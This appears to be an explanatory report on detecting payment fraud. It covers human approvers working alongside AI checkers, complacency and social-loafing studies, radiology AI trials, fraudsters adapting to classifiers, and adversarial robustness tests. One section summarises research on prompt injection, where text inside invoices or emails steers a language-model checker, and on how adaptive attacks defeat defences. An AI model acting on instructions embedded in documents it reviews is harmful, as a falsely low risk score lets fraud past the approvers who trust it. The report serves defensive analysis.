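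The fall in detection depends on what happens to flagged payments that nobody reviews. Aljumaily and colleagues assume automatic action on unreviewed flags, which for payments would mean refusing them. A company could instead release them when time runs out, and the same formula without the (1 − *p*) terms gives the results for that policy.

| Share of flags reviewed | Detection if the rest are refused | False alarms if the rest are refused | Detection if the rest are released | False alarms if the rest are released |
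|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 97.1% | 12.6% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 95.9% | 10.9% | 22.1% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 88.5% | 0.7% | 88.5% | 0.7% |

If the company releases payments that nobody reviews, reviewing more of them always catches more fraud. Having a person confirm each alert catches less fraud only when compared with automatically refusing every flagged payment, and few companies would automatically refuse one in eight honest payments.

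A rough calculation supports confirmation even then. Among 100,000 payments with 20 frauds, moving from 12% to full review would let through about 1.7 more frauds but prevent about 11,900 wrongful refusals. If each fraud costs $48,000 and each review costs $20, full review pays for itself when a wrongful refusal costs more than about $28, which it easily can if an unpaid supplier stops deliveries.

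The simulation fixes the analysts' catch rate at 90%, however many alerts they face. If fatigue reduced it to 70%, full review would stop only 69% of attacks. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that they left out fatigue and assumed analysts pick alerts at random instead of starting with the riskiest. Their numbers are illustrative, but the formula implies that a company needs to measure how often its reviewers release a flagged payment that is fraudulent.

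### From security alerts to payments

The low precision, the benign triggers and the danger of a wrong clearance that nobody sees again all carry over to payments. Showing evidence is probably valuable there too, because a reviewer can do more with the original email asking for new bank details than with a sentence saying that the request looks normal.

Analysts at outsourced security centres told Alahmadi and colleagues that they tend to report too much because they fear looking incompetent or incurring fines if they miss something. A payment reviewer, however, has more reason to release payments too readily, because the supplier wants its money, a colleague wants the delivery, and in a fraud the criminal may be the one phoning to complain about the delay.

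Payment reviewers also face tighter deadlines. Some tickets in the university study stayed open for days, but a payment held overnight may miss its due date. Mistakes are also harder to undo. A security team that dismisses one alert may catch the intruder later. Yang and colleagues found that about a third of successful attacks came to light after the first day, but by then a wire transfer may be impossible to recover.

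Payment reviewers have the advantage that a call to a known number usually settles the matter, and they may also have far fewer alerts. The invented company's 1,018 flags a year come to about four per working day, or two hours of careful checking. At that volume, letting AI close flags would save little time and could hide frauds that the checker had already found. A bank that screens payments for thousands of companies can't phone about every flag, so it has a much stronger reason to use AI triage and to keep rechecking a sample of what the AI closes.

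## Do two approvers and a model catch more than two approvers alone?

When an AI checker passes a fraudulent payment, the two approvers can still refuse it. Whether the company catches more fraud with the model depends on how much the model stops and how carefully the approvers examine the payments it passes. Arithmetic shows how much less careful they can become before the company catches less fraud than it did without the model. No experiment covered here has measured this decline in care in payment approvers, but psychologists have measured it in people who inspect images, circuit boards and chemical processes.

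### The arithmetic of combined checks

If each approver catches a share *p* of frauds, and one approver's misses are independent of the other's, both miss a given fraud with probability (1 − *p*)², so the pair catches a share 1 − (1 − *p*)². If each approver catches half of all frauds, the pair catches 75%.

Now add an AI checker that stops a share *a* of frauds. Each approver catches a share *q* of the frauds the model misses. This *q* may be lower than *p* because the approvers look less carefully, or because the frauds that remain are harder to recognise. The total catch rate is

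*a* + (1 − *a*)[1 − (1 − *q*)²] = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)².

The model makes the company worse off if more frauds get through than before, which means (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)² is greater than (1 − *p*)². Dividing both sides by 1 − *a* and taking the square root gives the break-even point. The company catches less than it did without the model once

*q* < 1 − (1 − *p*)/√(1 − *a*).

If each approver catches half of frauds without a model (*p* = 0.5) and the model stops 60%, the break-even value of *q*, each approver's catch rate with the model, is 1 − 0.5/√0.4, or about 0.21. Each approver's catch rate could fall by more than half before the two approvers and the model caught fewer frauds than two approvers alone. If the model stops only 10% of frauds, the break-even *q* is about 0.47, so slightly less careful checking would cancel the model's contribution.

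A company might use the model to replace one of the approvers. The total is then 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*). To match two approvers alone, the remaining approver has to catch at least 1 − (1 − *p*)²/(1 − *a*) of what the model misses, which is 37.5% with the stronger model and about 72% with the weaker one. An approver who used to catch 50% is unlikely to catch 72%. If the approver's catch rate stays at 50%, the model has to catch at least as much fraud as the person it replaced.

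The table gives the total catch rate for both arrangements. Without a model, the two approvers catch 75%.

| Each approver's catch rate on what the model misses | Two approvers, model stops 60% | Two approvers, model stops 10% | One approver, model stops 60% | One approver, model stops 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 78% | 80% | 55% |
| 40% | 86% | 68% | 76% | 46% |
| 30% | 80% | 56% | 72% | 37% |
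| 20% | 74% | 42% | 68% | 28% |
| 10% | 68% | 27% | 64% | 19% |
| Break-even rate | 21% | 47% | 37.5% | 72% |

These numbers are illustrative. They are based on the assumptions that either approver can stop a payment by refusing it, that no reviewer releases a fraud the model has stopped, and that every fraud costs the same. They leave out the cost of false alarms and the protection a second person gives against insider theft, which a company partly loses when it replaces that person with software.

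### When both approvers miss the same frauds

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. A second approver adds less when the frauds that fool one person tend to fool the other. Suppose half of all frauds are crude and half are skilful, and each approver catches 80% of the crude ones and 20% of the skilful ones. Each catches 50% overall, but the pair catches 96% of the crude frauds and 36% of the skilful ones. That is 66% in total, compared with 75% if their errors were independent.

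This can also make a useful model look harmful. Suppose the model stops all of the crude frauds and 20% of the skilful ones, which is 60% overall. Only skilful frauds now reach the approvers, so each approver catches 20% of them while working as hard as before. The company's total catch rate rises from 66% to 74%, but the formula shows a slight loss because 20% is just below the break-even rate of 21%. The formula is wrong because it puts the approvers' earlier combined catch rate at 75%, when it was 66%.

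Another version doesn't require the approvers to be independent. Let *P* be the share of frauds the pair caught before the company had a model, and *Q* the share the pair catches of those the model misses. The company is worse off if *Q* is below (*P* − *a*)/(1 − *a*). In the example, that threshold is 15% and *Q* is 36%, so the company is not worse off. Using this version with measured results for the pair is safer, because nobody can work out from one approver's catch rate how much the other adds.

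### What a partner does to effort

People may put less effort into checking because someone or something else is checking too. Psychologists call this social loafing. In early experiments, people pulled less hard on a rope when they pulled it with others. The effect tends to be larger when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner does well and when both partners do the same work. Payment approval can meet all three conditions. For example, the bank records who approved a payment, but not whether either person compared the account number with anything.

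Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, looked for social loafing in a simulated chemical plant. Their 36 participants, all but one of them students, spent 48 minutes doing mental arithmetic, exchanging coolant and supervising an automated process. They could check each of the automated system's 144 decisions against the raw data. Some participants were solely responsible for these checks, while others were told that a partner was supervising the same process and that only the team's result would count.

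| | Decisions fully checked, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Person working alone | 112 | 78% |
| Person with a partner | 85 | 59% |
| Pair, counting checks by either partner | 125 | 87% |

If people with partners had checked independently and as much as people working alone, each pair would have covered about 137 decisions. The second person therefore added about 13 checks instead of 25, and the gain of 13 could have been due to chance. People working alone checked slightly more as the session went on, while people with a partner checked slightly less. The automated system made no errors during the experiment, so the experiment measured how much people checked rather than how many errors they caught.

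Cymek also measured errors in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), which describes two experiments with a similar combination of tasks. Participants who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation made fewer checks than people working alone, and each found 25% fewer of the system's failures. Together, a pair did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals.

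A 25% drop in each person's detection rate shouldn't cancel the benefit of a second person unless the first is already very good. If partners' misses are independent, the benefit disappears only when someone working alone would find at least 89% of failures. Two approvers who would each catch 50% alone would each catch 37.5% after the same drop. Together they would catch 61%, which is less than the 75% they would catch without the drop but more than one person would catch alone. Either the people working alone in the 2018 experiments found almost everything, or partners tended to miss the same failures, or the experiments were too small to detect a modest advantage. The result is therefore good evidence that sharing a task reduces effort, but weaker evidence that a second approver adds nothing.

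The effect of feedback looks more reliable because an earlier experiment by Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, found a similar result. In that experiment, too, people with a partner checked less and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure, and expecting individual feedback reduced the effect of having a partner.

Two approvers may already check less carefully because each relies on the other, and an AI checker gives them something else to rely on. If adding one lowers each approver's catch rate from 50% to 35%, the combined catch rate still rises from 75% to 83% with the model that stops 60% of frauds, but falls to 62% with the model that stops 10%.

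### Seeing what the first checker decided

Approvers usually work one after the other, and the second can see that the first has approved the payment. The alternative is a blinded check, in which the second approver doesn't see the first one's decision. Cymek and Manzey compared the two arrangements in experiments published in 2022, in which participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks.

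Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, found that neither inspector loafed when the second couldn't see the first's verdicts. When second inspectors saw the verdicts of a highly reliable partner, they checked much less and missed more defects than people working alone, and they didn't put the effort they saved into their other tasks. Pairs still found more defects than individuals in both versions.

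Cymek's 2024 experiments repeated the comparison with only one task. Participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for the letter E hidden in visual noise, while ignoring similar Fs. One image in ten contained an E. The images were blurred until participants moved a sharpening tool over them, so the software could record how much of each image they examined and for how long. The blinded experiment had 60 participants and the other had 57.

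In the experiment without blinding, second inspectors saw marks that they believed a partner had made. The marks came from a script that marked every target in the first three quarters of the session and none in the last quarter, so only the last quarter tested whether second inspectors could find what their partner had missed.

| Share of targets found | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
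|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded, whole session | 40% | 50% | 46% | 71% |
| Partner's marks visible, last quarter | 36% | 44% | 34% | 67% |

In both experiments, pairs found far more than people working alone. The differences between individuals were small enough to be due to chance. Two independent people who each found 40% would together find 64%, and the blinded pairs did at least that well. They also raised more false alarms than people working alone (3.0 per session versus 1.6).

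Second inspectors who saw a partner's marks spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, though this was not significantly less than the 7.6 seconds of people working alone. They also raised fewer false alarms, averaging 0.4, compared with 1.6 for people working alone and 3.8 for first inspectors. They seem to have become reluctant to mark anything their partner had not. An approver who is reluctant to question a payment that a colleague or a model has already passed would also raise fewer false alarms, but could let frauds through.

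Cymek formed these pairs by combining the results of people who believed they had a partner but were using unconnected computers. This is a fair test of a blinded check, since the inspectors wouldn't have communicated anyway. It is a less convincing test of the arrangement in which the second inspector sees the first's marks, because the second inspectors were responding to a script instead of the actual marks.

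Cymek suggests that people loafed less in 2024 because they had only one thing to do. A manager who approves payments between meetings is more like the busy participants in 2022, and a reviewer who examines flagged payments all day is more like those in 2024. But the experiments also differed in other ways. In 2022 the partner reported only that a product was defective, while in 2024 the marks showed where to look.

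The partner's reliability also matters. Cymek describes an experiment in which people checked documents that someone else had already reviewed. They spent less time and missed more errors if the earlier reviewer had been highly reliable, but not if that reviewer had been poor. In another study, people inspected ultrasound images of a copper component. Some were told that the first inspector was very experienced, but they could see that the inspector had found only 66% of the flaws. They did no worse than people who hadn't been told.

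If approvers respond in the same way, they will make the least effort when the AI checker is strong, which is also when the break-even formula allows the largest drop in effort before it cancels the checker's benefit. Seeing a checker miss frauds would keep them alert. But approvers seldom see a payment checker's misses, so they may rely on a weak checker as much as on a strong one.

### Checking after a robot

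None of these experiments had a machine as the first inspector. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested this in *Lean back or lean in?* with 42 students, who searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Some worked alone. Others were told that a robot arm had already examined the boards, and they saw its marks on the images. The robot's inspection was staged, and the researchers had prepared the marks.

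Each quarter of the session contained 24 defects. The robot marked all of them in the first three quarters, then missed five in the last. People checking after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, while people working alone found 4.2. The reported *p* value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07, so the difference could be due to chance.

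The two groups examined the same area of the boards and took about the same time. Cymek and colleagues suspect that people working after the robot searched without paying full attention. If that is right, a company couldn't detect this inattention from records of how long an approver had a payment open.

The robot and the person together still did better than a person alone. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects. If participants kept all those marks and found 3.3 of the other five, they reached about 94 of 96, or 98%. People working alone found about 80%. The next table shows that the comparison with two people is closer. The row for two people is calculated assuming independent misses and no loafing, so it is a generous estimate.

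| | All 96 defects | The 24 in the last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 80% | about 80% |
| Two people (calculated) | 96% | 96% |
| Robot alone | 95% | 79% |
| Robot, then one person | 98% | 93% |

Replacing one of two people with the robot would have slightly improved detection over the whole session but slightly reduced it in the quarter of the session when the robot made mistakes. The break-even formula gives the same result. To match two people who each find 80%, a person working with a robot that finds 95% has to catch only 23% of the robot's misses. If the robot finds 79%, the person has to catch 81% of its misses. Participants caught 66%, which is enough in the first case but not in the second.

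The experiment can't show whether the cause was social loafing or automation complacency. Having a partner could make participants loaf, but they had also just seen that partner get 72 defects in a row right, which would lead them to trust it. Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, use the term "algorithmic loafing" for following a machine's recommendations without thinking them through, which covers some of both. Both lower *q*, so the arithmetic is the same.

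It is unclear whether the effect would be larger at work. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* quotes a prediction that people lose much more motivation during long, routine shifts without monitoring or feedback. Laboratory participants may also try harder because they know researchers are watching them.

Some research, however, suggests that people work harder in a group. The University of Münster's *Teamarbeit und Synergie in Gruppen* summarises laboratory and field studies in which they did, and lists a 2022 article whose title states that members of groups in field settings often do. An important cause was the feeling that others depended on their contribution. A treasury analyst who knows that nobody else will phone the supplier may well feel that way, but a colleague who releases a batch after a clerk, a manager and a model have all passed it has less reason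 to.

### Radiologists and AI in Sweden

Breast screening has provided a large real-world test of AI in a system that relies on two people. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the Swedish randomised trial mentioned earlier. AI-supported screening found 80.5% of cancers (95% confidence interval 76.4 to 84.2), compared with 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) for two radiologists without AI. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly received a negative result.

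In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), an AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. As a result, radiologists made 44% fewer readings than in the group without AI. At least one radiologist looked at every examination, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself.

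The radiologists saw the score from the start. For the riskier examinations, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the software hid these marks until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading, so radiologists were supposed to search the image themselves first. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to influence the radiologists, expecting them to raise fewer false alarms when they knew an examination was low-risk and to miss less when they knew it was high-risk.

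The AI had replaced one of the two readers for more than nine examinations in ten, and screening still found more cancers. Two details suggest that the radiologists were still using their own judgment. They were told to call back every woman in roughly the highest-risk 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 38.9% of them. The advantage over standard reading also grew during the trial, from 20% more cancers found among the first 80,000 women to 29% more among all of them. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to work with the AI. Any complacency that developed over those 20 months was too weak to reverse the gain.

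The catch rates of 73.8% without AI and 80.5% with it are the share of known cancers that screening found. The rest appeared later, within two years or before the next screening. Screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, while about 82 and 93 appeared later. The AI group thus had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer that appeared later, and that second difference was not statistically significant. Some of the extra cancers would probably have stayed hidden for more than two years without AI. Finding them early may still be valuable, but it raises the catch rate without reducing the number of cancers that appear during the follow-up period.

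### When two radiologists kept working

The Swedish trial mostly tested one person with AI against two people. Another Swedish study more closely resembles a company that keeps both approvers and adds a model. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023), two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital without seeing the others' results. If any of the three suspected cancer, two radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to call the woman back. The researchers could then calculate what each combination of readers would have found.

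| Initial readers | Cancers found | Women without a cancer diagnosis sent to discussion | Women called back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | 3,854 | 1,629 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 | 4,711 | 1,556 |
| AI alone | 246 | 2,916 | 861 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 | 5,733 | 1,716 |

Two radiologists and the AI found 19 more cancers than two radiologists alone, an increase of 8%. They also sent almost 50% more women without a cancer diagnosis to discussion, though most of them were not called back. The radiologists did their first readings without seeing the AI's results, so this is a good estimate of what a model adds when it has little effect on how people work. The AI's manufacturer, Lunit, reimbursed the hospital's costs and paid speaker fees to one of the researchers, but the funders had no role in the design or analysis.

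The 19 extra cancers are far fewer than we would expect if the AI's misses were independent of the radiologists'. We can't calculate catch rates from the study, because nobody knows how many cancers all three readers missed. As a rough guide, suppose the two radiologists found 73.8% of cancers, as in the other Swedish trial. (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* gives about 70% to 72% for Germany, which also uses two readers.) Then there were about 339 cancers, and the radiologists missed 89. The AI on its own found 246, or 73%. With independent misses, the three readers together would have found 93%, but they found 269, or 79%.

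On these assumptions, the AI found 91% of the cancers the radiologists had found and 21% of those they had missed. Some of the missed cancers were probably too small to see on any image. Some frauds must also leave no trace in the payment data or paperwork, and neither a model nor a second approver will catch those unless someone phones the supplier.

Part of the shortfall came from people overruling the AI. Women whom only the AI had flagged were less likely to be called back. Dembrower and colleagues think the radiologists in the discussion leaned against calling these women back because they knew two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious. A payment reviewer may likewise lean towards releasing a wire transfer that a model has held if two people have already approved it. In the break-even formula, *a* therefore has to be the share of frauds that the company stops because of the model, which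 may be lower than the share the model flags.

Hospitals elsewhere have had similar results when AI replaced one of two readers. Allegretto's *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening* reports that researchers led by Ritse Mann in the Netherlands found more cancers with one reader and AI than with two readers. AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* reports that cancer detection also rose in Stockholm after the Karolinska Institute replaced one radiologist with AI in 2023. The Stockholm result compares two periods, so other changes may have contributed. Together with the trials, these results make it hard to argue that adding AI to a two-person check generally weakens it.

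### Tumours don't adapt

Payments differ from mammograms in ways that make this evidence less reassuring for a company. Screening finds about five or six breast cancers per 1,000 women, roughly 30 times the rate of fraud in the invented company's payments. Most of the radiologists in the larger trial read more than 5,000 examinations a year, and they learned from later tests whether the women they called back had cancer. An approver may have a different main job and see no confirmed fraud in a year.

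The biggest difference from payment fraud is that a tumour can't learn which images receive a low score. The AI's catch rate could therefore depend on much the same patterns in 2022 as in 2021, and the radiologists were right to adjust their attention to it. Fraudsters can change their methods when a payment fails, so a model may stop a smaller share of frauds over time.

In the illustrative calculation, suppose a company's model stops 60% of frauds and its two approvers have grown used to it, so each catches only 30% of the rest. The company then stops 80% of frauds, up from 75% without the model. It does better with the model as long as the model stops at least 49% of frauds. If fraudsters find a method that cuts the model's catch rate to 10%, and the approvers don't notice and each still catch 30% of the rest, the company stops only 56%.

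## How fraudsters adapt to an automated check

A company normally measures a model's catch rate on past frauds, most of which were committed by criminals who weren't facing that model. Criminals who do face it control some of the information it reads, such as the amount, the timing and the wording of the invoice. They also find out which requests get paid and can repeat those. The catch rate may fall as a result, and if it falls far enough, two approvers with a model can catch less fraud than the two approvers did alone.

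A model's catch rate can fall even if no criminal studies the model. Suppose 90% of frauds use one scheme and 10% use another, and the model catches 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. Overall, it catches 82% of frauds. Criminals who use the first scheme rarely get paid, so some give up or switch to the second. Once the two schemes are equally common, the same model catches only 50% of frauds.

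European payment data show a shift of this kind. Since 2020, EU law has required strong customer authentication, which means payers must prove their identity in at least two ways. This is a fixed rule, not an AI check, but criminals have had years to respond to it. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) finds that authentication still works against the frauds it was designed to stop. Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require authentication. Newer frauds often target exempt payments or trick the real customer into authenticating.

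In card fraud, the criminal usually issues the payment order, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025). With bank transfers, the main problem in nearly every reporting country is manipulation of the payer. Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn* (2025) reports that manipulation accounted for more than half of the value of fraudulent transfers in 2024, a sharp rise from 2023. Total fraud stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments, so authentication is still useful.

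### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives a formal account of this behaviour as a game with two players. The first publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their data. The second can then change their data, with some effort or expense, to get a better result. For example, the number of books in a home is a good predictor of success at school, but if a school used it to select pupils, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

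Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the classifier accepts data *x* and −1 if it rejects them, and let *c*(*x*, *y*) be the cost of changing the data from *x* to *y*. The person chooses the *y* that maximises *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*). Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected person changes their data only if a change that gets them accepted costs less than 2. A designer who knows the costs can allow for this in advance, for instance by requiring more books than a family would bother to buy.

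Hardt and colleagues tested the idea on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. Their classifier did better than a standard one even when there was only a little manipulation. But they simulated the spammers' responses, so the test doesn't show how real spammers would have reacted.

Fraudsters may be able to adapt even though banks don't publish their fraud models. Hardt and colleagues argue that information can leak and that outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) adds that people who don't know the rule will still try to improve their results.

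An older laboratory study suggests that keeping a detector's workings secret offers limited protection. In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Carminati, Polino and Zanero (2020) used two real bank datasets to create frauds designed to escape detection. Between 60% and 100% succeeded, depending on the detector. The simulated attacker did significantly better only when it knew everything about the detector.

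### When looking ordinary means asking for less

To make a fraudulent payment look ordinary, criminals often have to ask for less money. In an invented example, ten criminals a year each ask the food manufacturer for $400,000, and its approvers catch half of the requests. The company then adds a model that holds every payment above $50,000 to a new account, and reviewers stop all the frauds among them. Criminals who work this out ask for $50,000 instead. The approvers still catch half of these smaller requests, so each one brings in $25,000 on average. Since larger requests now bring in nothing, the switch is worthwhile for the criminals if the extra effort costs them less than $25,000 per request.

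| | Fraudulent requests | Amount of each | Caught by the model | Caught by approvers, of the rest | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 10 | $400,000 | – | 50% | $2,000,000 |
| Model, before criminals adapt | 10 | $400,000 | 100% | – | $0 |
| Criminals ask for less | 10 | $50,000 | 0% | 50% | $250,000 |
| Approvers also become less watchful | 10 | $50,000 | 0% | 20% | $400,000 |
| Criminals also send five times as many requests | 50 | $50,000 | 0% | 20% | $2,000,000 |

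When fraudsters switch to smaller sums, the model's catch rate falls from 100% to zero, but the company still loses far less than it did without a model. This holds even if approvers get worse at spotting fraud because they seldom see it (the prevalence paradox). The benefit disappears only if fraudsters make up for the smaller sums by sending many more requests, which is harder for them because each request takes work and gives the company another chance to discover the scheme.

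The limit doesn't stop a fraud whose amount is already ordinary. A criminal who redirects the payment for the packaging supplier's real $48,000 invoice doesn't have to steal less to avoid the check.

Amazon uses a rule that is stricter for larger orders. As Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, explain, the rule lets an order through without investigation if its probability of fraud is below

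1 − (*vd* − *c*) / (*v*(*m* + *d*) + *f*),

where *v* is the order's value, *m* the profit margin, *d* the share of the value lost in a fraud, *c* the cost of an investigation and *f* the cost of annoying an honest customer. With a margin of 10%, a loss of 90%, and invented costs of $20 for an investigation and $10 for annoyance, a $100 order passes if its probability of fraud is below 36%. A $10,000 order passes only if it is below about 10%.

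Butler and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, write that fraudsters probe for gaps and that their orders tend to cluster just below the cutoff. They illustrate this with a drawing but publish no data on it. Their system updates itself continuously and gives the most weight to newly labelled orders near the cutoff. They report a visible fall in losses but don't say how large it was.

In *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) studied 26 million real payment events at Ant International, a digital payments company. In one card fraud they traced, the criminal repeatedly tried a fixed amount and, after refusals, tried a lower one. A rule based on this pattern matched 3.95% of fraudulent payment sequences and 0.25% of legitimate ones. The pattern was therefore about 16 times as common in fraud,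 but 96% of fraudulent sequences didn't fit it.

### Robustness tests of fraud models

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a model's performance falls when somebody alters its data on purpose. It tests three kinds of model on four public datasets: a neural network, XGBoost and a combination of several models. Each model's score is the area under its precision-recall curve. A perfect model scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the share of fraud in the data.

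In the main test, a program with full access to the neural network made small changes to each record to mislead the network. The researchers first let the program change any field, then required it to produce valid records and change only fields that a fraudster or borrower could control.

| Data | Share of fraud or default | Unaltered data | Any field can change | Valid records, controllable fields only |
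|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 0.17% | 0.683 | 0.598 | Not tested |
| Online payments | 3.5% | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.412 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.6% | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.501 |
| Loans | 20% | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

When attackers could change any field, the network lost between 12% and 99% of its score. But many of the altered records were impossible, such as a card that was partly Visa and partly Mastercard. Under the realistic restrictions, the network lost 5% of its score for online payments, 20% for simulated card payments and 66% for loans.

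Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the model relies on fields the attacker can change. Borrowers report their own income and the purpose of the loan, whereas online shoppers can't edit the platform's internal records about them.

The way researchers exclude impossible records also greatly affects the results. A common shortcut is to let the program change anything, then discard the invalid records. On the loan data, this left about 4 records on which the model's verdict changed, which would suggest that the model was safe. When the program had to respect the restrictions from the start, there were about 2,832. Both counts include changes in either direction, so not all are bad loans that came to look good.

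The best model also depended on the test. In a separate test on online payments, where the program had access only to the models' outputs, the neural network was the most robust of the three when any field could change. After the researchers discarded invalid records, XGBoost was the most robust and the neural network was the least.

A company can't use these results to estimate its own risk. None of the datasets contains business transfers, and the loan data concern default instead of fraud. The researchers didn't test XGBoost, which many companies use, under the realistic restrictions. They also limited the size of the changes statistically, without considering what each change would cost a criminal. Still, the comparison between loans and online payments suggests that it would be useful to ask a vendor how much of the score comes from information supplied by the person requesting the money.

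### When a language model reads the documents

A language model that reads invoices and emails can find problems that a payment score would miss, such as a letter that contradicts the contract. But it receives both its instructions and the documents as input, and it doesn't always keep them apart, so text in a document can influence the model's review. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

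Defences often look more effective in tests than they are. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five language models working as agents, which can take actions such as making a payment. Many defences did well against a fixed set of attacks but much worse against attacks that adapted to them. One filter blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o mini, but 28% of the adaptive attacks succeeded. Defences that restricted what the agent was allowed to do held up better than those that tried to recognise malicious text. Agents were most vulnerable when the user gave them an open-ended task and let the contents of a document determine which action to take.

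*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. Fixed attacks against Claude Haiku 4.5, working as an agent without the paper's defence, succeeded 1.5% of the time. Two automated attackers and seven human experts, who spent 144 hours, then looked for attacks on a smaller set of tasks. At least one of their attacks worked in 97.6% of cases.

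The researchers' defence converts an untrusted document into an image before the model reads it. Models can read text in images but are less likely to act on instructions written there, probably because developers mostly use text to train them to follow instructions.

| Cases in which an adaptive attack succeeded | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, reading a document | 100% | 17.8% |
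| GPT-5.4 mini, working as an agent | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reading a document | 98.2% | 10.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, working as an agent | 97.6% | 9.5% |

This is a large improvement, but a defence that lets through one attack in ten is still too weak for a bank. Larger models resisted fixed attacks better. Even without the defence, no fixed attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded in the document test, and under 1% did in the agent test. Newer models may also resist adaptive attacks better. The defence applies only to documents that arrive as text, and many invoices arrive in other formats.

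Both are laboratory studies, and neither tested a fraud checker or documented a real payment fraud committed this way. They measured whether an attacker could get a model to take an action that its user hadn't asked for. A company can guard against much of that by not allowing its checker to send money. It's harder to guard against a wrong verdict, because giving a verdict is the checker's job. If approvers trust the risk score, a low one is enough to get a fraudulent invoice paid. A company can limit this risk by having a separate model score the account and payment history without reading any text from the requester.

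### Deceiving someone with authority

Instead of trying to evade the model, criminals can also deceive an employee who has the authority to request a payment. The best-known example is the fraud against the engineering firm Arup, which news outlets reported in February 2024. An employee in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call that used deepfaked faces and voices to impersonate senior executives.

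*AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia analysis that gives the authors' own views, describes this case without naming the company. It puts the loss at 25 million Hong Kong dollars, or $3.2 million, but the figure in the headline of the CNN report it cites is $25 million. It also describes a case in the United Arab Emirates in which criminals cloned an executive's voice and persuaded a bank manager who had spoken to the real executive before to approve a $35 million transfer.

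When a fraudster tricks an employee into making a payment, many of the usual warning signs are absent. The employee logs in from their own computer, follows the normal procedure and believes the payment is genuine. A model that checks for stolen passwords or unfamiliar devices will find nothing wrong.

The payment may still look unusual. Jagtiani and colleagues suggest that a model check whether the payee is new, whether the amount is large compared with past payments, whether payments are going out unusually fast and whether the destination is risky. A convincing face on a video call doesn't change any of these. The analysis doesn't report whether a model screened the Arup payments, so we can't tell from this case whether one would have stopped them.

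A genuine acquisition can also involve a large, urgent payment to a new payee, so these signs are a reason to phone the executive but don't prove fraud.

There may be little time for that call. Jagtiani and colleagues write that traditional wire fraud took two or three days, while deepfake fraud often takes less than 90 minutes and sometimes 10 to 30. They take these figures from other publications, so the figures are better evidence that some frauds are very fast than that most are. An automated hold is useful against fast fraud because software can stop a payment in seconds and give people time to check it.

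### How defenders can respond

Retraining can help a model handle altered records. In the FraudBench experiments, Zeng and colleagues retrained the neural network on data that included such records. Under the realistic restrictions, its score rose from 0.105 to 0.316 on loans, slightly above the original network's score on unaltered data. Its score also rose from 0.412 to 0.453 on online payments and from 0.501 to 0.577 on simulated card payments. They tested the network on the same general kind of attack it had trained on, so a new kind might lower its score more.

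Ant International tested two retrained fraud-detection models in a 30-day trial on live payments. The artificial frauds used for retraining came from a program built by He and colleagues, which learns from real cases how fraudsters respond to refusals. When flagging the riskiest 2% of payments, one model went from catching 40.7% of the fraud to 43.9%, and the other from 41.8% to 44.6%. The company caught 393 more fraudulent payments and prevented $9,738 in losses, or about $25 per payment.

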